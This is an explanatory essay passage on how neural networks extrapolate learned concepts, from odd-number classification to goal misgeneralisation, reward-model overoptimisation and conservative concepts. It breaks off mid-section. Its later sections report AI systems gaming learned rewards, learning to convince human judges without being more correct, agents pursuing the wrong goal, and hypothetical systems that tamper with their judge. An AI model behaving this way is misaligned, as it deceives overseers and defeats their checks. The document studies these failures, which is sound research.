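Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, trained larger networks to tell odd numbers from even ones, using numbers up to about 4.3 billion. A network with two hidden layers of ReLU units did no better than chance, about 50 percent, when given the raw value. It scored 86.4 percent with decimal digits and 100 percent with binary digits. The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the network failed on raw values even without having to extrapolate.

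Rounding may explain part of that failure. The 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use can't store any odd number above 16,777,216. If the researchers used it, more than 99 percent of their numbers lost their last bit before reaching the network. The 64-bit format has the same problem above about 9 quadrillion, and 9^999 is too large for it to store at all.

The base in which a number is written also matters. In base three, a number is odd when its digits add up to an odd number, so "odd" depends on every digit. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained 56 transformers on the same arithmetic task, each with a different base from 2 to 57. The task was to apply two operations to an odd number, with the number's last binary digits determining how many times to repeat each one. After about 300 million examples, accuracy was 99.7 percent in bases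 24 and 32, but 37 percent in base 11 and 25 percent in base 3. Accuracy was at least 88 percent in nearly all the even bases and below 82 percent in most odd bases.

However, the transformers all learned the same groups of numbers in the same order, and the numbers in each group had the same binary ending. Even the base-11 model learned to recognise two of these endings. A poor encoding therefore made learning much slower but didn't hide the pattern completely.

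### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the graph of a unit with a single input has two straight pieces and one bend. The sum of a layer of such graphs is a straight line beyond the last bend. Past that point, each unit in the next layer receives straight lines as input, so it can bend only once more before it too becomes straight. The whole network therefore has a finite number of bends.

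To label the numbers from 1 to N correctly as odd or even, the output has to cross zero N − 1 times, which takes at least N − 2 bends. A bigger network can alternate for longer, but every network has a last bend, past which the output crosses zero at most once more and the network then gives the same answer for every larger number.

In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda proved that as the input grows in any direction, the output of a ReLU network of any depth approaches a straight line, while that of a network with the S-shaped activation tanh approaches a constant. They also trained networks with 512 hidden units on four functions, using data between −5 and 5 with a gap in the middle. Over 21 runs, neither kind of network continued a sine wave beyond that range.

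Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's output starts to follow a straight line almost immediately outside the training data, where such a line accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the output. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from zero. In their experiments, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

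The same networks can continue a linear function correctly if the training data cover every direction from zero, which for a single input means both positive and negative numbers. The Arbital examples are all positive, so even if the concept were linear, the networks would not be guaranteed to predict correctly at −1.

### Continuing a periodic function

Ziyin and colleagues proposed the activation function x + sin²(ax)/a, which they call Snake. Two Snake units are enough to represent "odd". If a is π/2 and one unit receives x while the other receives −x, their sum is (4/π) sin²(πx/2), which is 0 for every even number and about 1.27 for every odd one. Training has to find a suitable value of a, or the designer has to supply it. When Ziyin and colleagues tested a Snake network on a sine wave, it continued the wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height.

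Later work confirmed that models that learn a wave tend to fail at continuing it (*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, 2022). In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), a small change to a network's design reduced its error on a sine wave outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082. The same change raised its error in continuing the tanh function, which levels off, from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

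Changing how the input is encoded can have an even larger effect. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the sine of x between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π. Its average test error was 155.9 percent when it was given x itself. A network of the same design had a test error of 0.3 percent when given the sine and cosine of x, although the training errors were about equal. The same change in encoding reduced the error of TabPFN, a ready-made model for tables of data, from 226.2 to 0.1 percent with no change to its weights.

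The second encoding works because it wraps the number line around a circle, so the test inputs land on points the network was trained on. For whole numbers, the equivalent encoding is the sine and cosine of πx. It maps every odd number to (0, −1) and every even number to (0, 1), so 9^999 becomes identical to 3.

Choosing this encoding assumes the answer. Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine with a polynomial that stays within 1.1 percent of it over the training range but diverges from it outside that range. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with sine and cosine inputs would have had an error of 99.8 percent. They also proved that when noise hides the difference between two functions on the training range, no test on data from that range can reliably tell them apart. "Odd" and "todd" agree exactly below 1,000, so no amount of data from that range could show that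 the circle is the right encoding.

Encoding a number in binary builds in fewer assumptions about the target. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) trained a plain network on waves between 0 and 0.7 and tested it from 0.7 to 1. The table gives the typical error for a sine wave, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as always predicting the average.

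| Waves between 0 and 1 | 16 binary digits | Sines and cosines at 16 fixed frequencies | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| About 22.6 | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| 17 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.990 |

The network with the real value also failed to fit the training data, so its poor scores aren't only due to poor extrapolation. The success of binary digits at 22.6 waves is harder to explain, and Powell and colleagues say they don't know why it happened. The result is also limited, because they tested only one design, on exactly periodic waves, and only up to the end of a fixed range.

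The method failed when training stopped at 0.5 or earlier, because the first binary digit was then always 0. When training stopped at exactly 0.5, the network ignored that digit and repeated its answers from the lower half for inputs above 0.5. A network could likewise ignore most of the digits of 9^999, since the seven examples use only the last five of its 3,167 binary digits. This is harmless for "odd", because only the last digit determines whether a number is odd.

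Inputs that were always 0 in training can still affect a network's predictions, though. Training can't correct their weights, because changing those weights has no effect on the error. In a network with hidden layers, the weights keep their random starting values unless the designer adds a penalty that shrinks unused weights, as Powell and colleagues did. Without the penalty, 9^999 would switch on roughly 1,600 of these inputs, and their combined effect could outweigh that of the last bit.

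### When the output drifts towards a constant

As inputs become unfamiliar, the predictions of many deep networks approach a constant instead of following a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The more the inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions usually came to the best constant answer, the one a model would give if it knew the training labels but couldn't see the input. For the Arbital labels, that would be a 57 percent probability of yes for every number.

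Kang and colleagues attribute this to the signal shrinking from layer to layer, because unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the weights less well. The network's built-in constants then determine the output. In the networks they examined, those constants together gave roughly the best single answer to give for every input.

Predictions did not always move towards the constant. Images designed to fool a classifier produced stronger signals and predictions farther from the constant. A model that estimated people's ages gave predictions closer to the constant when photographs were blurred, but farther from it when they contained specks of noise, perhaps because the specks looked like wrinkles.

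The results on straight lines and on constants use different notions of "far". Xu and colleagues used larger and larger inputs, while Kang and colleagues mostly used unfamiliar inputs that were not much larger. A number encoded as a real value can be far from the examples only by being much larger or smaller than them. In binary, 9^999 is a long, unfamiliar pattern of zeros and ones, so drift towards a constant is a more plausible risk than a straight line.

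The network's design also affects predictions far away. *Exactness at Inference* predicts that outputs will diverge when a network has few inputs, an unlimited output and no normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network). The activation function GELU, common in transformers, doesn't prevent this. Of 15 GELU networks trained on x² between −3 and 3, 14 had outputs that grew without limit in both directions. Turning the output into a probability doesn't help much either, because a score that keeps growing pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

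A single normalisation step limits a network's output. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved this for extremely wide networks in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* and saw the same effect in small ones. But a limited output can still be a poor guess. Their normalised networks levelled off even when the target was a straight line, which the plain network continued correctly. In *Exactness at Inference*, a network with S-shaped units trained on x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 3, the average of x² over the training range.

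### Symbols on a circle and symbols as integers

The theory of the lowest-degree fit also depends on the encoding. Abbe and colleagues gave each input two possible values, 1 and −1. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied inputs that can be one of several symbols. They compared encoding the symbols as complex numbers equally spaced around a circle with encoding them as plain integers.

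With the circle encoding, they proved that random features models learn a function of the lowest possible degree, provided that the target depends on only a few of many inputs. With the integer encoding, the models can learn a function of higher degree. In one example, the right answer is always 1, and the first input, x1, is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but with the activation function (1 + x)² the model approaches (2/5)x1 + 3/5. The two agree when x1 is 1, but when x1 is 2 the model's answer is 1.4.

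They also trained a transformer on the product x1·x2, where each input was −1, 0 or 1 and at least one of the two was always 1. The lowest-degree fit is again x1 + x2 − 1. The transformer instead came very close to a formula of degree 4:

(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1·x2 − x2² + x1²·x2²)/2.

| x1 | x2 | Target | Lowest-degree fit | Degree-4 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
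| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The formula equals the smaller of the two inputs in all nine possible cases. The transformer had therefore found a high-degree rule that is short to state in words. The result depended partly on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the transformer had not settled on any formula after 6 million steps, though its answers still seemed to depend heavily on the product. In another test with integers, where the right answer was always 1, Pushkin and colleagues found that a transformer did learn the lowest-degree fit.

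The degree of the polynomial needed to represent "odd" depends on how the number is encoded. If the input is the last decimal digit as an integer from 0 to 9, a polynomial that gives 1 for odd digits and −1 for even ones needs degree 9, because its sign must change nine times. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, degree 5 is enough, because the fifth power of a digit's position is −1 for odd digits and 1 for even ones. If the input is the last bit, the degree is 1.

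A network that learns "odd" from binary digits may be unable to represent that rule when it receives the same numbers in another form. Switching between universal description languages has a weaker effect, because it changes the length of a rule but both languages can still express it. A ReLU network that receives each number as a real value can't represent "odd" for all whole numbers, however large the network is, so its simplest rule for the seven examples has to be something else. Predicting its answer for 9^999 from a preference for simplicity therefore requires specifying the encoding.

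## What happens when a system searches for positive cases

A system that only judges numbers people give it may never encounter 9^999, in which case its answer about that number does no harm. But numbers like this will come up constantly if the system searches for or generates numbers that its rule accepts, because the rule then affects which numbers it encounters.

### The arithmetic of search

There are 5 × 10^953 positive odd numbers below 10^954, and only ten of them are 19 or less. A system that picked from the full set at random would get one of those ten about twice in 10^953 tries. Counting every odd number with 900 digits or fewer as similar to the examples would make little difference, since those numbers are only one in 10^54 of the total.

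With the rule "all odd numbers", a search for the largest accepted number below 10^954 always returns a row of 954 nines, and raising the limit produces a longer number. If the teacher's concept stops below the limit, the search is certain to return a number outside it. With the rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19", the same search returns 19, which is one of the examples.

Search can also make a rule fail even if it is almost always right. Suppose a rule is wrong about one in a million of the cases its source produces, and that these mistakes score higher than any correct case. A system that draws n candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a mistake whenever the candidates include one. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n, which is 0.1 percent for a thousand candidates, 63 percent for a million and 99.995 percent for ten million. The Occam bound allows this because keeping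 the best of n can make a case up to n times as likely as it was in training, which raises the limit on the error by up to the same factor.

### The smiling-faces argument

In 2001 the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build more intelligent machines to value what the simple machines had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky objected that strange things could satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003) quotes an early version of this objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, where the example is "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". By 2006 Yudkowsky's example was tiny smiley faces.

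In Yudkowsky's Arbital article, a machine learns the simplest concept that separates smiling faces from everything else in its training cases. That concept may also accept a smiley face built from a few molecules, which has the properties the concept uses but is otherwise unlike a smiling person. Yudkowsky compares this to accepting 9^999 because it is odd. A powerful machine that aims for as many smiles as possible would then choose the molecular ones, because it can make far more of them. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms, so if a molecular smiley took a million atoms, one body would contain enough for roughly 7 × 10^21 smileys.

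The argument depends on both the broad concept and the search. A program that sorts holiday photographs could have the same concept and never make a mistake, because none of the photographs would show molecular smileys.

In Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008), a machine trains on labelled smiles, frowns, cats and vehicles, and later encounters two molecular smileys. As with the seven numbers, the labels fit both a rule that counts the new cases as smiles and a rule that doesn't.

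The essay also argues that even a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile could go wrong, by fixing people's faces in permanent smiles and making copies of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate names for these two kinds of failure. In *goal misspecification*, the goal people give a system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, as smiles are for happiness. The odd-numbers problem applies only to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, as when it counts a molecular smiley as a smile.

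### Hibbard's reply

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard calls the argument contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to fill the galaxy with smileys to be too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Even simple neural networks can learn to do that.

Yudkowsky answers that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle whether both belong to a concept. Anyone can distinguish 9^999 from 19, but both are odd. Yudkowsky (2006) adds in an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, that while the machine is weak it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody labels them "not a smile". Once it can make them, the vast number of smileys outweighs people's frowns.

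A network could learn to reject smileys from labelled examples, as Hibbard says, but somebody would have to think of smileys first. The search would then move to another kind of case that nobody had labelled, such as the mannequins. Similarly, adding 9^999 alone as a negative example would still let the learner choose 9^999 + 2.

Hibbard had already changed the proposal. In a 2004 paper, he wanted machines to keep relearning what human happiness looks like, guided by whether people agree with them. In the next day's email, also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) asks Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. It would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and combine people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so that adding more people brings no gain.

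Averaging is a good reply to the claim that the machine would prefer smileys because it can make more of them. But it doesn't remove the effect of search, because a machine can also look for whatever has the highest score per case. *Magical Categories* also objects to the relearning, because the machine could make copies of something that resembles programmers expressing agreement. The imaginary wish-granting machine in Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a similar flaw. Its user can press a button to register regret, and the machine avoids any future in which the button is pressed. In one future that scores very well, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

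### Knowing what people meant

A related objection is that such a powerful machine would surely know what its designers meant. Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* suggests that calling a machine superintelligent when it makes this kind of mistake requires a strange definition of intelligence.

The usual answer is that a system can know the intended concept and still act on a different one. Suppose a program has learned the rule "all odd numbers" from the seven numbers, and also contains an excellent model of the teacher. The program prints the largest number the rule accepts. The model may correctly predict that the teacher will reject that number, but the program doesn't use the prediction when choosing what to print. People are a real example, since they know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

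This answer shows that knowledge is not enough, but designers could make the program use that knowledge. They could tell it to print the largest number that the model of the teacher predicts the teacher will accept. The result would then depend heavily on how accurate that model is for numbers the teacher has never considered.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have trained agents that competently pursue the wrong feature, though nobody has built a machine like the one in Yudkowsky's argument. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was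 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" both fitted every training level. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of ability. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward in the new setting and behaviour better explained by pursuing a goal than by fixed reactions. "Go to the wall" would also explain a run to the end of the level, but further tests favoured "go right".

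An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes reach it by accident, so the success rate is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of each level learned to find coins anywhere. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. The original levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but that hadn't helped. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right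 corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

An agent can also learn to treat a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

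*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises the problem. Suppose two goals have exactly the same best behaviour in every training environment, but in some other environment any behaviour that is best for one is very bad for the other. A training method that guarantees only that the agent behaves in the best way during training may then produce a capable agent with either goal. This applies the counting argument about consistent rules to agents. The paper proves that the bad outcome is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

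*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which features agents prefer. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts at each kind.

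The agents had not been trained to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more than shape in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Both results come from simple games, and which feature matters more seems to depend on the details of the objects and the training.

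### Searching against a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The reward model has learned a concept of a good answer, and training searches for answers that fit this concept by shifting the language model towards whatever gets a high score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as the search gets stronger. Because human judgments are expensive, a large reward model (6 billion parameters) stood in for human judges. Smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) learned from its comparisons. The researchers then had a language model write n answers to a prompt, kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, and checked how the large model scored it.

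As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. They measured the amount of search by how far the chosen answers had moved from the language model's usual ones, using a standard quantity called KL divergence. For the best of n answers it is K = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √K, the true improvement closely followed

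R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and is gone by d = α/β. If quality peaked at 32 answers, for example, the formula would put it back where it started at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the scores would not normally produce such a fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, where both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than the average answer. Noise accounts for half of the apparent gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers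 were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and a strong search will find answers far longer than anyone wants.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

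When a system searches for the highest-scoring answer, the errors that matter are the ones near the top of the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of search against it does harm. Similarly, a learner that wrongly thinks 4 is odd will still find an odd number when it searches for the largest one. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that too much training against a flawed score will eventually lower quality, which is too strong as a general rule.

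How much search a reward model can support depends on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for a simplified case in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and K as the allowed amount of search, the average improvement is at most

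σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that any given answer suits the prompt. The reason for the second term is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Under the independence assumption, the learner is like a network with a separate symbol for each number, which learns nothing about 5 from a label on 3. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, but Aouad and colleagues found the same slow growth when they tested some. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the comparisons, and smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from them. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, the best improvement from any amount of search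 closely followed a straight line against √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. A line against log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while a line against M itself reached only 0.571. The theory suggests that developers can let the number of candidates grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, and that searching harder than this risks overoptimisation.

### What language models change

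Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that would learn "smile" from scratch. Today's language models start with much richer concepts, and if asked, they would probably not classify a molecular smiley face as a happy person.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic. Barnett separates three tasks: understanding what people value, stating it in a form a machine could use as a goal, and making the machine care about that goal. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it gave its judgments in text that anyone could check. In Barnett's view, this accomplishes much of the second task, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had described as hard, but leaves the third unsolved. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence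 to have trouble modelling reality accurately. One of his colleagues conceded that neither of them had foreseen such good language ability so early.

Barnett is right about the original example. A learner that already knows what people mean by happiness is much less likely to settle on a concept that includes smileys. But Barnett's evidence concerns questions that people thought to ask. A system that used a model's judgments as its goal would search for cases the model judges positive, which could include cases nobody thought to ask about. The reward models in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues were built from language models, and they still supported only a limited amount of search.

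Search can also find weak points in how people check a language model's work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment in which a program repeatedly changed a prompt to improve its score. One change raised a measure of the match between the model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had started to imitate the wording of the expected explanations, but it was no more precise at its actual task, identifying defects.

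Even a judge who has exactly the intended concept can be misled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

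## Narrower concepts, declining to judge, and asking for more labels

A system that searches for positive cases will tend to find cases that its rule wrongly accepts. A learner can guard against this by preferring narrower rules, declining to judge some cases, or asking for labels for cases on which its candidate rules disagree.

### Charging for every case accepted

Yudkowsky's Arbital article proposes the *conservative concept*, a rule that is fairly simple and also accepts as few cases as possible. One way to make this precise is to charge a rule for every case it accepts. If a rule takes L bits to state and accepts N cases, the learner picks the consistent rule with the lowest value of

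L + cN,

where c is the charge in bits for each accepted case.

Suppose the numbers stop at 100, so that "all odd numbers" accepts 50 of them. The rules have the same lengths in the toy language as before, except that "prime" now takes five bits instead of three. This makes "primes from 3 to 19" slightly longer than the odd range, which matches Yudkowsky's ranking. The table gives the total for each rule.

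| Charge per accepted number | All odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Primes from 3 to 19 | Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 28 | All odd numbers |
| 0.5 | 28 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 30 | Odd range |
| 2 | 103 | 34 | 32 | 36 | Primes |
| 4 | 203 | 52 | 46 | 44 | List |

The chosen rule changes at charges of about 0.32, 1 and 3.3 bits. All four rules fit the seven labels, so the labels can't show which charge is right. With a charge of 4 bits, the learner never recognises a new member of the concept.

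The learner's choice also depends on its vocabulary. As the penalty for accepting more numbers rises, the learner picks each of the four rules in turn only if the word "prime" takes four to seven bits. If it takes three, the primes rule is as short as the odd range and accepts fewer numbers, so the learner never picks the odd range. If it takes eight or more, the learner skips the primes rule and goes straight from the odd range to the list.

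Raising the upper limit on the numbers to 1,000 lowers the penalty at which the learner gives up "all odd numbers" from 0.32 to about 0.03. With no limit, any penalty above zero makes the total for "all odd numbers" infinite. The size principle also favours narrow rules, but there the number of random examples determines how strong the preference is, whereas here the designer has to choose its strength.

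A reader of the Arbital article asks whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives (cases it wrongly accepts). Another reader suggests counting each false positive a hundred times as heavily as a case wrongly rejected. Yudkowsky replies that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so anyone proposing this has to explain how. The number example supports his reply. All four rules get all seven examples right, so each gets a penalty of zero however heavily mistakes on those examples are weighted. The charge makes a difference because it also applies to numbers that nobody has labelled.

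### A sixth burrito

Yudkowsky explains the aim with the *burrito problem*. People show a system five burritos and five other things, then ask it to make a burrito that is safe to eat. A rule that accepts only the exact molecular arrangements of those five burritos would forbid every new one. The simplest rule that separates the examples might allow a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the negative examples contained any.

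Given a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, the learner would add "no botulinum toxin" to its rule. The new rule would still allow ricin. After a negative example with ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine, and so on for every poison nobody had thought to include.

A learner that prefers short rules could eventually replace the list of poisons with a general exception. If naming each poison takes 10 bits and the concept "poisonous" takes 45, the general exception is shorter once the list reaches five poisons. But this works only if the learner already has a concept of poison that includes the ones nobody mentioned. The exception also doesn't cover burritos that are dangerous for another reason, such as containing broken glass.

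A conservative learner would instead fit a narrow rule to the positive examples. None of the five burritos contained poison, so a rule based closely on their ingredients would exclude poisons that nobody had listed. The rule would still have to allow a sixth burrito.

Taylor et al. (2016) give a similar example in a research agenda on AI alignment. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should make a fairly average screwdriver, not a tiny one that is cheaper to produce. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often set variables that are not part of its objective to extreme values. The search for the largest odd number did this with the size of the number. Taylor et al. are unsure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural kind.

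Applying the penalty to burritos would also require a way to measure how many possible burritos a rule accepts. Nobody can count them the way one can count the odd numbers up to 100, and different measures could favour different rules.

Yudkowsky adds that the rule should apply to the burrito itself, not its picture, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. He also extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, instead of inventing molecular machines to assemble one.

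### Does the learner lack the concept or misapply it?

Paul Christiano (2016), an American AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in a comment on the burrito problem. He distinguished two situations. In the first, people give the system examples and hope it extends the concept as they intended. In the second, "burrito" means whatever a certain judge would call a burrito given enough time, and the system only needs to avoid mistakes in predicting that judge.

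Christiano feels hopeless about the former situation and thinks conservative concepts are unnecessary in the latter, because a learner that can tell which things are definitely burritos can earn a high reward by making only those. Ordinary training would therefore produce the caution that Yudkowsky wants to build in.

In the number example, if the teacher gave seven labels and left, the learner cannot find out whether 9^999 belongs to the concept. But if the teacher can rule on any number, and the learner loses points whenever it names one that the teacher rejects, it will do better to name 7 than 9^999. This supports Christiano, provided that any member of the concept is good enough. A reward for naming the largest possible member would give the learner a reason to try uncertain cases again.

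Yudkowsky replies that generalising cautiously from a few burritos seems much easier than building an ideal judge, which might have to know every poison people could ever detect. He also asks whether the system could tamper with the judge, or use a poison its builders didn't know.

To Christiano, the proposal looks much more feasible if the judge needs to be only somewhat more capable than the system making the burritos. A judge that checks one burrito in a hundred can spend 50 times as much effort on each as the maker did, and checking will still take only half as much total effort as making. Christiano thinks a somewhat more capable judge is probably enough, but describes finding a strategy that lets the judge win as the biggest open problem for the approach. Random checks are a good way to train a learner, but they would leave 99 burritos in a hundred unchecked, which is a serious weakness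 if a single bad one is a disaster.

In another comment, Christiano (2016) suggests that the learner keep several hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the thing that scores highest on a single hypothesis. The Bayesian learner from the earlier calculation works this way, and after four random positive examples it would choose a number within the range of those examples.

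Yudkowsky doubts that this is always conservative. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the most probable burrito might be one that is fresher than any real burrito. Or the learner might model how people judge burritos and produce a strange object that makes them certain it is a burrito. He concedes that considering enough hypotheses might amount to conservatism in practice.

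### Loopholes in a narrow rule

A strong search could find loopholes in a conservative concept too. Suppose the teacher meant the primes from 3 to 19, the learner inferred the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and a system searches for the number with the most divisors that the learner's rule accepts. The rule accepts nine numbers and is wrong about only two of them, 9 and 15, but the search returns 15.

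Yudkowsky suggests two safeguards. The system could show unusual steps or results to a user before acting, which works only if the user can recognise a bad one. Or the definition of "conservative" could exclude a case if no other accepted case has the target property. This would exclude 15, the only accepted number with four divisors, but it would also exclude 19, one of the teacher's own examples, from a search for the largest number. Yudkowsky also mentions the related difficulty that anything the system plans is unusual simply because the system planned it.

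*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent whose caution depends on a single adjustable number, much like the penalty for accepted cases. A more pessimistic agent is more reluctant to make unprecedented things happen and needs more observations before it starts to act. The paper also predicts, without proving it, that such an agent would be less likely to do better than a human.

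### Answering only when the candidates agree

A learner can also decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. In *open-category classification*, for example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs should answer "neither" or "I don't know" when given a picture of an aeroplane.

The most cautious learner answers only when every rule that fits the examples gives the same answer. Taylor et al. describe a form of this called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a person supplies the label whenever the learner abstains. Each label rules out at least one rule, because the rules gave different answers for that case. A learner that starts with k candidate rules therefore abstains at most k − 1 times, and it never answers wrongly if the right rule is among them.

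How often it abstains at first depends on the hypothesis space:

- If the candidates are Yudkowsky's four rules, the learner abstains on every unlabelled odd number, because the list rejects them all and "all odd numbers" accepts them all.
- If the candidates are the 82 rules that fitted in the earlier hypothesis space of ranges within 1 to 100, it abstains on 41 numbers: 1 and the odd numbers from 21 to 99.
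- If every possible rule is a candidate, the learner abstains on all 93 unlabelled numbers.

Taylor et al. suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. With the 82 rules, that set is the odd numbers from 3 to 19. This version of conservatism needs no penalty, but it depends entirely on the choice of hypothesis space. If the teacher's rule isn't in that space, the learner's candidate rules may all agree on a wrong answer, which the learner then gives. Taylor et al. also note that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite ones.

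### A guarantee for arbitrary test cases

The Occam bound doesn't apply when new cases come from a different source than the training cases. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for this case by allowing the learner to abstain. The learner receives n labelled cases from the training distribution P and n unlabelled cases from any test distribution Q.

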